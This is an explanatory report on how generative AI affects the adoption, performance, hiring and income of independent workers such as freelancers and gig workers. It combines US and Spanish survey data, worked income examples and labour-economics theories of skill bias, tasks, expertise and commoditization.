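# Who benefits from AI tools in independent work: evidence on adoption, skill and inequality

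## Independent work and how benefit from AI is measured

Independent workers sell their work directly to clients or customers rather than working as employees. Examples include translators, plumbers, drivers who find passengers through an app, and students who design logos at weekends. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, independent workers have had easy access to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. They choose these tools themselves and usually pay for them, and the results affect their own income.

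Researchers disagree about who benefits most from AI. It might help weaker workers produce work nearly as good as the best, which would narrow the gap between them. It might instead favor people who already have education, skill or loyal clients, or the gain might go mostly to clients through lower prices. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers study different people and count different things as a benefit.

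### Who works independently

Freelancers sell knowledge work such as writing, design or programming. Many find clients on online labour platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where a client hires someone for a single job. The solo self-employed, who run a business without staff, include many freelancers but also electricians and hairdressers.

Independent work includes more hands-on work than the word "freelancer" suggests. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), independent contractors made up 28.1% of workers in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media in July 2023. Their share was also high in personal care and service (19.7%), construction and extraction (15.1%), and cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds (13.2%). Chatbots are less useful in hands-on jobs such as roofing, where they can help with little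 beyond quotes and invoices, than in writing, where they can draft an article.

Side income is money from independent work that supplements a main source of income, such as a job. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Gig Work*, which covers 2024, groups odd jobs, selling things, short-term rentals and driving for an app as "gig activities". Only 21% of the people who did any of these reported them as their main job, and 70% spent less than five hours a week on them. A monthly AI subscription takes a much larger share of the earnings from a few hours of gig work than of a full-time designer's income.

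Drivers and couriers who work through apps get most of the public attention. Garin (2024), who works with US tax records, found that they account for the whole rise in app-based work since 2014, and that people typically earn little from such work each year.

Informal workers are the largest group by far. Under the international standard described in People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*, their work is not effectively covered by labour law, taxation or social protection. The International Labour Organization puts their number at about 2.1 billion for 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). They make up nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa and 3.6% in northern, southern and western Europe. The 2.1 billion includes employees whose bosses never registered their jobs, so it is not a count of people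 who sell their own work. A closer figure is the World Bank's estimate that 46.4% of the world's workforce is self-employed, cited in Ruul's *Freelance Economy Report 2026* (2026). That figure includes subsistence farmers and street traders.

### Why the counts differ

The United States has the most data, and its published counts of independent workers range from a few million to more than seventy million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 60,000 households a month and asks about the main job and, since 2023, a second job. The Federal Reserve asks about any gig activity in the past month, including selling used clothes. Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2026), in *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, asked only about work arranged through digital platforms. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, used the tax forms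 that more than 90 labour platforms file for the people they pay, rather than surveys. The largest number comes from the consultancy MBO Partners, as reported by Ruul, a company that sells invoicing and payment services to freelancers.

| Who counts | Period | US count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors, main job | July 2023 | 11.9 million (7.4% of the employed) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
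| Independent contractors, second job | July 2023 | 1.9 million | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Platform work as primary job | Past week | 1.6% of adults | Atkins and colleagues |
| Any platform work | Past six months | 4.4% of adults | Atkins and colleagues |
| People with a tax form from a labour platform | 2023 | 5.6 million | Garin and colleagues |
| Short-term tasks through an app or website | One month, 2024 | 4% of adults | Federal Reserve |
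| Any gig activity | One month, 2024 | 20% of adults | Federal Reserve |
| Any independent income | 2025 | 72.9 million | MBO Partners, in Ruul |

The two rows from Atkins and colleagues come from one survey, so different samples cannot explain the gap. The share nearly triples when the question covers six months instead of a week and is no longer limited to primary jobs. A longer window has a similar effect in tax data. *The Gig Economy and Entrepreneurship*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nearly 10 million Americans did gig work at some point in a decade.

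Some people also don't think to report gig activities as work. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 28% of those who did gig activities also answered that they were not working for pay or profit. Any questionnaire that opens with "did you work last week?" and skips the job questions for people who say no will miss them.

Tax records avoid that problem but miss some platform workers. The number of people who received a tax form from a platform tripled between 2019 and 2023, but Garin and colleagues cannot tell how much of this was real growth. Many ride-hailing drivers earned too little for their app to have to file a form, while delivery apps report anyone who makes $600 or more. A driver who switched from carrying passengers to delivering groceries in 2020 could therefore show up as a new worker. Contract work outside the platforms, which would include many freelancers, fell by over 11% from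 its pre-pandemic level.

The 72.9 million figure is more doubtful. Ruul splits it into full-time, part-time and occasional workers, but the three groups add up to about 62 million. Ruul also describes the total as roughly one in five working Americans, but Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that about 161 million people are in work, so the share would be closer to 45%. The figure is best read as a loose upper limit on how many people earned anything independently in a year.

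Global counts of online work are even less precise. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* gives a range of 154 million to 435 million people, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The low figure comes from web scraping and website traffic and excludes China. The high figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries and includes "marginal" workers, who do under ten hours of gig work a week and earn under a quarter of their income from it. Using the survey method, the World Bank counts 132.5 million main gig workers, who earn either more than half their income from 10 to 19 hours of gig work a week or more than a quarter from 20 hours or more.

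When a report gives the share of "freelancers" who use AI, the first thing to check is which of these populations it sampled. The official US count is also getting old, since its fieldwork took place eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The bureau ran the survey again in 2025 and has been rewriting its questions on app-based work for a 2026 round, according to *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026).

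### Working without an employer

Independent workers pay for their own AI subscriptions, learn the tools in unpaid time and bear the consequences of a bad choice, whereas an employer can buy tools in bulk, vet them and train staff during paid hours.

The income is less steady too. In the Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*, 58% of self-employed adults reported in 2025 that their income varied from month to month, compared with 28% of employees. Because of this, 22% of the self-employed had struggled to pay bills, compared with 10% of employees. A wage gives an employee some protection when the price of the firm's product falls, but a freelance copywriter loses income as soon as clients start paying less per article. Garin and colleagues note that US platform workers, as independent contractors, also go without minimum wages, overtime, sick leave and state unemployment insurance. According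 to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), the International Labour Organization adopted a convention in June 2026 that sets baseline protections for platform workers whatever their legal status. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

However, independent workers keep the time they save with AI, whereas an employee who finishes early normally owes those hours to the employer. For example, a translator might charge a fixed $240 for a document that takes eight hours, or $30 an hour. If AI cuts the job to five hours, the translator earns $48 an hour. But if the client learns how the work is done and offers only $150, the rate falls back to $30. A translator who bills $30 an hour would earn $150 instead of $240 as soon as the job took five hours. Couriers save little time this way because a chatbot doesn't shorten their trips.

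### Education, skill and occupational class

Education, skill and occupational class can rank the same worker differently. Education is the highest qualification someone has completed, skill is how well they do a given kind of task, and occupational class groups workers by type of job and position in the labour market. A self-taught programmer with no degree and two hundred excellent client reviews ranks low on education and near the top on skill, and counts as a professional by occupational class. A history graduate who delivers meals ranks high on education and low on occupational class, and nobody has measured their skill at tasks other than deliveries.

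Population surveys record education and occupation because they are easy to ask about, but they almost never measure skill. Lloro, Zabek and Merry (2026), in *Highlights from the 2025 Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking*, report that more educated workers use AI more, and that the share using it ranges from 4% in building and grounds cleaning to 56% in computer and mathematical jobs. A self-taught programmer without a degree is therefore in a low-use group by education but in the highest-use group by occupation.

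Experiments usually measure skill directly, with a test or with each person's output before the tool arrived. Online labour platforms record ratings, past jobs and past earnings, which are decent proxies for skill but also reflect time on the site, since even a highly skilled newcomer has no reviews. Tax records measure income well but don't measure skill. "AI helps the less skilled most" and "the better educated use AI most" can therefore both be true, because the first compares the size of gains by skill and the second compares adoption by education.

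### Adoption, performance, hiring and income

"Benefit" can refer to any of four outcomes. Adoption is the use of an AI tool for work, over a stated period and at a stated frequency. Performance is how fast or how well the person then works. Hiring is whether clients choose that person. Income is what the person earns after costs.

Adopting AI does not necessarily improve performance. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* found that one in four US workers had used generative AI for their job in the month before the 2025 survey. Of these users, 81% agreed that it saved them time, but only 52% agreed that it improved quality. Both figures are based on workers' opinions, as the survey did not measure how long the work took or how good it was.

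Better performance does not necessarily bring more work. Clients compare freelancers with each other, so if every illustrator on a platform becomes 30% faster, none gains an advantage over the others. Clients may also decide that the tool is good enough to use without hiring an illustrator. Even freelancers who win more jobs may not earn more, because income depends on price as well as volume. Twelve jobs at $80 bring in $960, while ten at $100 bring in $1,000, even before subtracting the tool's subscription fee.

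AI can also affect the income of freelancers who don't use it. They may earn less because their rivals use it, or more because clients want someone to fix AI-generated drafts. A comparison of users with non-users would not measure either effect.

### Exposure scores and research designs

An AI exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers start from a list of the tasks in each job, have experts or an AI model rate them (or match them against patent texts), and combine the results into one number per occupation. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared many such measures and found that they agree in rating high-wage jobs as more exposed. They report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries, where informal work is most common. The scores measure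 what is technically feasible and leave out cost, law and habit. A high score may mean that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more valuable. Because all translators get the same score, exposure also can't distinguish good translators from poor ones.

Ruul reports that freelancers who use AI charge 40% more per hour than those who do not. AI may have raised their rates, but some or all of the gap could be a selection effect, which is a difference between users and non-users that existed before anyone used the tool. Programmers, for example, use AI far more than cleaners do and charged more long before it existed. Ambitious people may also be quicker both to try new software and to raise their prices. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as occupation or education, but not for ambition if nobody measured it.

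Randomized trials deal with this by assigning the tool to people at random. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the tool. In the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, productivity gains are 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments in workplaces. They are generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the results probably overstate the tools' benefits. A trial that gives AI to two hundred writers also cannot show how the price of writing would change if every writer had it.

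Economists often study that kind of question with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Suppose weekly writing jobs on a platform fall from 100 to 80 after a chatbot appears, while jobs in a field that AI barely touches fall from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 jobs rather than −20, because the platform was losing some business anyway.

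The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that both fields would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Garin and colleagues needed a similar assumption to fill a gap in their tax data. From 2017, some large apps stopped filing federal forms for people below a $20,000 threshold, and nearly a million workers a year disappeared from the records. Massachusetts and Vermont still required a form from $600 upwards, so the researchers estimated the national gap by assuming that app-based work in other states had grown in proportion to those two. If it grew faster in the other states, their estimate is too low.

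Nobody can observe the trend that would have happened without the change, but similar movements in both groups in the years before it make the assumption easier to believe. Comparing freelancers is harder because writers who lose work may start bidding for jobs in the comparison field and push down earnings there, which would mean the change affects the comparison group too.

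## Why the same tool can narrow or widen income gaps

A freelancer who starts using AI can finish more work in a week. Rival freelancers can too, and if clients don't want that much extra work, prices fall. Both effects directly change the income of people who sell output rather than hours, because they earn the number of pieces they sell times the price of each. Whether AI narrows or widens the income gaps between them depends on whose output grows and whose prices fall.

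### Output, price and income

Suppose that a share *a* of the translators on a platform adopt AI, and that all the translators start with the same income. The adopters' output changes by *q*, the market price changes by *p* (a negative number if it falls), and clients buy everything on offer. The group's total income then changes by

*a*[(1 + *q*)(1 + *p*) − 1] + (1 − *a*)*p*

The expression in square brackets is the proportional change in an adopter's income. Adopters sell (1 + *q*) times as much at (1 + *p*) times the price, and subtracting 1 from the product gives that change. Non-adopters sell as much as before, so their income changes by *p*. The weights *a* and (1 − *a*) are adopters' and non-adopters' shares of the total.

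If half the translators adopt the tool, with their output rising by 40% and the price falling by 20%, adopters earn 12% more (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). Non-adopters earn 20% less because they have no extra output to offset the lower price. The group as a whole earns 4% less.

In this example, an adopter earns 1.4 times as much as a non-adopter at any price of translation. Each translator therefore has a reason to adopt as long as the subscription costs less than the gain, even if they all end up poorer when everyone adopts. Adopters earn less than they did before the tool once the price of translation has fallen by more than about 29%.

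The formula simplifies to (1 + *aq*)(1 + *p*) − 1, which is the proportional change in total output times price. The group gains if clients buy so much more at lower prices that their total spending rises, which economists call a demand elasticity above one. In the example, clients bought 20% more after a 20% price cut, so total spending fell by 4% (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether a productivity gain creates or destroys jobs. Demand elasticity probably varies a lot between kinds of freelance work. If prices fell sharply, a company might have ten times as many documents translated, but a couple would still need only one set of wedding invitations.

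The assumption that clients buy everything freelancers produce is a strong one. If clients start using chatbots themselves, freelancers may be left with work they can't sell at any reasonable price, and the formula will overstate their income.

### Two writers

An invented example shows how the income gap between two writers can narrow while their combined income falls. A senior writer sells ten articles a week at $100 each, and a novice sells five at $60. AI raises the senior's output to 11 articles and the novice's to nine. Clients now see little difference between the two and pay $50 for an article by either. The senior's weekly income falls from $1,000 to $550, and the novice's rises from $300 to $450. The senior used to earn more than three times as much as the novice and now earns about a fifth more. Together they sell five more articles a week than before but earn $300 less.

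Small changes to the assumptions give quite different results:

| Case | Senior | Novice | Joint income | Senior's income ÷ novice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | 5 × $60 = $300 | $1,300 | 3.3 |
| Both adopt, one price for all | 11 × $50 = $550 | 9 × $50 = $450 | $1,000 | 1.2 |
| Only the senior adopts, one price for all | 11 × $50 = $550 | 5 × $50 = $250 | $800 | 2.2 |
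| Only the senior adopts, both prices halve | 11 × $50 = $550 | 5 × $30 = $150 | $700 | 3.7 |
| AI rewards judgement, old prices hold | 20 × $100 = $2,000 | 5 × $60 = $300 | $2,300 | 6.7 |

When only the senior adopts AI and clients pay everyone $50, the novice earns less than before AI, but the gap shrinks because the senior loses even more. A narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that novices are better off. If clients keep paying more for the senior's work and both prices halve, the ratio of senior to novice income rises to 3.7, even though the difference falls from $700 to $400. Studies of inequality can disagree just because one uses ratios and another uses dollars.

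In the last case, the senior can tell a good AI draft from a bad one and the novice cannot, so only the senior's output grows. The case also assumes that clients will buy ten more articles a week at $100 each, which is a strong assumption.

The theories below can be read as different guesses about which of these cases is typical.

### Skill-biased technical change

Economists have long explained the growing pay gap between graduates and other workers by skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises the demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Acemoglu and Autor (2023), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, set out the standard version. It has only two kinds of worker, high-skill and low-skill, usually taken to mean people with and without a college education. The ratio of their wages is given by

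ln(*w*<sub>H</sub>/*w*<sub>L</sub>) = [(σ − 1)/σ] ln(*A*<sub>H</sub>/*A*<sub>L</sub>) − (1/σ) ln(*H*/*L*)

Here *H* and *L* are the numbers of high-skill and low-skill workers, and *A*<sub>H</sub> and *A*<sub>L</sub> measure how productive technology makes each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of worker can replace the other. A well-known estimate for the United States is about 1.4. At that value, if AI made graduates 20% more productive relative to everyone else, their relative wage would rise by about 5%. If AI gave the same advantage to non-graduates, the graduates' relative wage would fall by about 5%. (Below σ = 1 the signs flip, because a boost to one group then mostly raises the need for the other.)

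The usual account of skill-biased technology implies that better-educated freelancers pull ahead because they get more out of each new tool. The two-writer case in which the writer with better judgement gains more from AI is similar, but the advantage comes from skill rather than education.

AI may not fit the pattern. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 job tasks and found the most exposure in management, science and engineering, which pay well. If AI replaces workers in those tasks, it should hurt the highly educated more. But Schaal also found that better-paid jobs rely more on tacit knowledge, the know-how people find hard to put into words. AI might therefore favor senior workers over junior ones rather than graduates over non-graduates. In that case, an editor with thirty years' experience and no degree would gain on a recent graduate,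 the opposite of what a theory based on education predicts.

A more basic problem is that the standard version doesn't separate skills from tasks, so it can't represent a tool that does only half of someone's job.

### The task model

David Autor, Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others developed the task model to fill that gap. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the share of income they earned from it, which economists call the displacement effect. The machine also makes the product cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Wages could rise or fall overall, and new tasks can add to the demand for labour.

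The model needs some adjustment for people who sell output. A freelance podcast producer who charges by the episode, like the translator with a fixed fee in the earlier example, loses nothing when AI becomes able to cut silences. The producer loses income later if clients cut the silences themselves or rival producers lower their prices.

Two producers may also fare differently after the same change. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who have a separate skill level for each task. When AI takes over one task, skill at the others matters more. If AI takes over audio cleanup, a producer who is good at interviewing gains, while one whose main skill was cleanup loses. Freund and Mann estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

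In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model AI that can speed up a task, automate it or simplify it so that it takes less skill. They estimate that AI narrows wage inequality and raises average wages, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Most of the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were out of reach. Those workers also face the highest costs of adopting AI, which reduces the narrowing but doesn't cancel it. These costs may matter more for independent workers, who have no employer to pay for the tools or the training.

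### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who fared differently even though computers took over much of the routine work of both occupations. Between 1980 and 2018, average hourly pay for US accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Pay for inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. The usual task model predicts similar outcomes for occupations that lose similar tasks to machines.

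Autor and Thompson argue that computers removed the easy part of accounting clerks' work and the hard part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks no longer had to do basic bookkeeping and spent more time on problems that need training, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks no longer had to track stock and work out prices, which left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, so pay fell.

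In the formal model, each worker has a level of expertise *e* between 0 and 1 and can do any task of difficulty *t* ≤ *e*. An occupation combines generic tasks, which anyone can do, with expert tasks up to some maximum difficulty. Its workers must be able to do every task that machines cannot. Automation starts with the easier expert tasks, then moves to harder ones. As long as it stays below the occupation's maximum, workers become more productive, people with too little expertise still can't enter, and wages rise. When it reaches the maximum, anyone can do the remaining tasks, so the wage drops at once to the level of unskilled work.

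A legal translator could experience both stages with the same AI product. While it handles only the easy passages, the translator can finish more contracts and charge the same price as before. Once it also handles the difficult clauses, anyone who can upload a file can compete with the translator. Evidence that AI has helped a trade so far is therefore weak evidence of how a better version will affect it.

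In practice, automation doesn't always start with the easy tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's software first took over the thinking in warehouse jobs. The company now plans to automate much of the physical work with robots, which could make the remaining jobs more technical and better paid. Autor and Thompson also point out that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and a chore in another. An AI proofreader saves a professor some time, but it replaces part of the work an editorial assistant is paid to do.

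Their closest example to independent work is taxi driving. Thompson told MIT Sloan that knowing the streets set drivers apart until GPS automated that expertise, and the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers". Drivers who already knew the streets were worse off, but some of the newcomers presumably gained, since they chose the work over what they had been doing before.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in each task description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. Occupations that needed more expertise also paid more after adjusting for education, which supports treating expertise and education as separate.

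The results for employment are less solid. For the loss of routine tasks, Autor and Thompson found that the predicted effect on the number of workers was statistically significant only after they dropped four occupations that had shrunk drastically, such as telephone operators. They also assume that demand elasticity is above one, and they acknowledge that the accounting figures could also mean that clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

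In the model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount and earns the same wage. It therefore covers who can enter an occupation and what that occupation pays, but not the gap between a good translator and a brilliant one. For the model to account for the gap between the two writers in the example above, they would have to be in different occupations.

### Commoditization

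Clients may also stop caring which writer they hire. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model this for employers. A person still does every task, but for some tasks the result depends on the firm's technology rather than on the worker's know-how. One of their examples is coffee from an espresso machine compared with coffee made by a barista. The output of a job is

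*A* = *z*<sup>*s*</sup> ω<sup>1−*s*</sup>

where *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is how well the worker does this particular job, and *s* is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. Suppose one worker's ω is four times another's. With no standardization, the first produces four times as much. With half the tasks standardized the first produces twice as much, and with 90% standardized only about 15% more.

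Pay falls because the employer can fill the job with almost anyone and so has less reason to offer a good wage. Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to the growth of the largest US firms since 1980. In the model, when those firms raised *s* from 0.5 to about 0.63, output per worker rose by more than 25% and their wages fell by about 8%. Workers do find jobs faster in such a market. Similarly, a freelance designer might win more small jobs than before, but at lower rates.

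That extension needs care because the wage result depends on jobs that last. An employer can threaten to replace a worker only if the job keeps some value while unfilled. When Fukui and colleagues let unfilled jobs lose their value, the main results reversed, so that more standardization lowered output per worker and raised the workers' share of it. A company with a weekly newsletter is in roughly the same position as the employers in their main model, because it can drop one freelance writer and hire another, but someone who needs a best man's speech by Saturday is not. The wage result also requires firms to differ in how much they standardize. If they all standardize equally, workers can find another employer as easily as employers can find another worker, and labour's share doesn't change.

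Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, also raises the dependence on lasting jobs, and asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardized work more over time. Another limit is that the model doesn't directly compare seniors with novices. Its workers are all alike until they meet an employer, and then differ only in how well they suit a given job.

Freelance prices could converge even if clients have no special bargaining power. If AI makes the novice's article about as good as the senior's, clients will pick the cheaper one. This is enough to produce the first two-writer case, where everyone gets $50.

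### What evidence would favor each theory

Falling rates for freelance writers would fit nearly all of these theories. To choose among them, researchers also need to know how many people are selling, who they are, and how much prices vary within the trade.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-biased technical change | More educated or skilled freelancers pull ahead where AI use is common | Their advantage shrinks there |
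| Task model | Trades that lose tasks to AI lose both pay and workers | Pay and the number of workers move in opposite directions |
| Expert and inexpert tasks | Pay falls and newcomers arrive where AI does the hard tasks; pay rises and fewer people qualify where it does the easy ones | Pay changes in the same way whichever tasks AI takes over |
| Commoditization | Clients pay less extra for a strong record and move to cheaper sellers, though people still do the work | The extra pay for a strong record holds up |

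In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for roughly the pattern in the commoditization row, using contracts from Upwork. The skill-biased row depends partly on whose output AI raises most, which experiments can measure.

More than one of these processes can affect a trade in the same year. Autor and Thompson found that losing tasks acts like a fall in demand for an occupation, while a change in required expertise acts like a change in the supply of workers. The number of sellers can also be misleading. If thousands of new freelance writers appear, AI may have made writing easier to get into, or publishers may have laid off their staff writers. Job histories would help separate the two, since laid-off writers arrive with experience and most people drawn in by easier work don't.

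### Gaps within trades, between trades and with clients

The levelling effect, in which AI helps less skilled workers most, applies to people who do the same kind of work. It can narrow the income gap within a trade while the gap between trades grows. Suppose an electrician earns $900 a week with or without AI. In the first two-writer case, the writers' average income falls from $650 to $500. Their incomes are now closer to each other, but their average has gone from $250 below the electrician's income to $400 below it.

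If the writers had earned more than the electrician to begin with, the same fall would have narrowed the gap between the two trades. Schaal found the least exposure in maintenance, farming and construction, so falling prices in exposed trades would often cut the higher incomes. But pay in exposed trades may not fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a race between productivity and scarcity: AI raises pay by making people in an occupation more productive, and lowers it by letting more people in. The result can differ between occupations.

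Comparisons among workers also leave out the clients. In the first two-writer case, clients used to pay $1,300 for 15 articles. They now pay $750 for the same number and buy five more for $250. Most of the benefit goes to the buyers, and the company that sells the AI subscription also takes a share. This may reduce inequality overall if the buyer is a bakery that could never afford a writer before. If the buyer is a large publisher, the two writers' incomes become more equal, but both writers lose money to the publisher's owners.

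## Which workers use AI according to population surveys

Who gains from AI depends first on who uses it. Population surveys are the best guide to this because random samples include people with no interest in AI. In mid-2026, more than half of US workers had used AI for their job at least occasionally, and about one in six used it daily. Graduates and office workers used it most. Few surveys separate self-employed people from employees. Spain's official statistics do, and the two groups there used AI for work at nearly the same rate in 2025.

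### How many workers use AI

*Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running summary of its workplace surveys, reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026. Another 16% used it a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put daily use at 10% and total use at 45%, from a sample of 23,068. Samples of that size have little sampling error. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for Gallup's poll in early 2026.

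In a March 2026 household survey covered in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 1,309 employed people reported in June how often they used AI, on a scale from "multiple times a day" to "never". The margin of error was 2.7 points for the full sample of 1,533, which included people looking for work.

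The research group Epoch AI has polled Americans with Ipsos three times in 2026. In March, half of 2,021 adults had used an AI service in the past week, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). Half of the employed users used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks (Epoch AI, *AI is a common workplace tool*, 2026). The July poll covered only employed adults. Of the 1,103 who gave valid answers, 469 (43%, unweighted) had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. The margin of error for the whole July sample was 3.0 points (Ipsos, 2026).

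Two surveys from late 2025 are useful for comparison. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only generative AI. Napolitan News Service (2025) polled 1,000 registered voters online, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points.

| Source | Date | Any use for work | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | November 2025 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
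| Napolitan News Service | December 2025 | – | 52% | – |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |
| Ipsos for Groundwork | June 2026 | 62% | 29% (a few times a week) | 17% |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | – | about 43% | – |
| Gallup | August 2026 | 53% | 32% (a few times a week) | 16% |

The Census Bureau gives recent use as a share of people who have ever used AI at work, so its weekly and daily figures in the table are those shares multiplied by 55%.

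Daily use is similar across the surveys, at 12% to 17%, except in the Napolitan poll, which has no daily figure. Some of that spread is growth between November and August. Total use varies much more because it depends on how each questionnaire treats people who have barely tried the tools. In the Groundwork survey, 23% of workers chose "rarely", and excluding them would lower the total from 62% to 39%. The Census Bureau's list of 11 tasks may also remind people of uses they would forget if asked one general question. The Federal Reserve's figure of one in four workers is lower partly because it covers a single month.

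The Napolitan figure of 52% is harder to reconcile with the others. Gallup found that roughly a quarter of workers used AI at least a few times a week that autumn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* (2026). Napolitan's threshold was lower, at once a week or more, but Allen's weekly figure of 35% suggests that this explains only part of the difference. How pollsters recruit respondents probably matters too. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from the end of that year, found that 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60%) had used AI in the past week. Three months later, Epoch's poll with Ipsos, which recruits people by post from a random sample of addresses, put the share at 50%. AI use was almost certainly not falling, so the online sample probably overrepresented AI users.

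Some figures that look like adoption rates for individuals describe households. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57% of Americans used AI in June 2025, but the Census Bureau had asked whether anyone in the household had used it in the past two months, so one user was enough for a whole household to count. Only 21% reported household use of AI as an assistant for work.

### Can surveys separate people who work for themselves?

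Gallup samples people who work for organizations, so its survey isn't meant to include a freelance illustrator with no other job. Its figures are a good benchmark for employees but provide little information about other workers.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined "work" for its 2,015 October respondents as any activity done to earn money, including freelance or contract work and running a business, whether formal or informal. That definition covers nearly everyone who sells their own work. But Epoch asked the questions about jobs only of people whose profile in the Ipsos panel listed them as working full or part time, which may exclude someone like a retired teacher who tutors for cash. Someone with both a salaried job and a side business also gives one answer for the two. Epoch changed several questions for October, the first wave of a monthly series, so comparisons with March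 and July are uncertain.

Researchers can download individual answers to Epoch AI's polls, but Epoch removed the occupation and industry columns from the March data in August, according to that wave's documentation, *Polling on AI usage* (2026). Researchers therefore can't even roughly approximate independent workers by looking at artists or designers, many of whom freelance.

Surveys could separate these workers with few extra questions. WFH Research's *May 2026 Questionnaire* (2026) has a single employment question with different answers for ordinary employees, employees who earn "a lot of extra income from side jobs", self-employed business owners, and people who earn mostly as contractors or freelancers. Someone who makes $50 a month from side work would still count as an ordinary employee, but the question would distinguish freelancers from people on a payroll.

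Spain has the clearest official figures. INE, the national statistics office, publishes generative AI use among people aged 16 to 74 by their situation in their main job. The 2025 results were:

| Situation in main job | People | Any use | Use for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | 15.5 million | 43.9% | 26.7% |
| Temporary employee | 2.4 million | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Self-employed with staff | 1.3 million | 37.5% | 25.3% |
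| Self-employed without staff | 1.9 million | 36.4% | 24.0% |

In Spain, the solo self-employed were 7.5 percentage points less likely than permanent employees to have used AI, but only 2.7 points less likely to have used it for work. Among AI users, about 66% of the solo self-employed used it for work, compared with 61% of permanent employees. Having no employer doesn't seem to have kept many people from using AI in their work. The 2.7-point gap could come from the kinds of work people do alone, since the solo self-employed include farmers and shopkeepers as well as translators. To isolate the effect of working alone, INE would have to compare self-employed people with employees in the same occupation, such as translation.

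The Spanish table doesn't show side income, because it classifies people by their main job. It is also going out of date quickly. According to INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), the share of the whole population who had used generative AI in the past three months rose from 37.9% in 2025 to 54.8% in 2026, and use for work rose from 17.9% to 27.6%. Those work figures look low next to American ones because they include students, pensioners and the unemployed. Among employed people in Spain, the 2025 figure was 26.1%. The European Union's 15.1% for 2025 looks low for the same reason, since The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026) reports it for everyone aged 16 to 74.

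### Does education drive adoption, or do the tasks?

In every survey that reports education, AI use is higher among the better educated. In the Census Bureau's March survey, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 25% of those with some college and 16% of those with a high school diploma or less.

Graduates may use AI more because education makes them more confident with a tool that runs on written instructions. But they also tend to hold jobs full of reports, spreadsheets and emails, and a warehouse worker with a master's degree would have little use for a chatbot during a shift. Among independent workers, if education itself matters, a self-taught programmer is likely to adopt AI later than a graduate who writes code, but just as early if the tasks matter instead.

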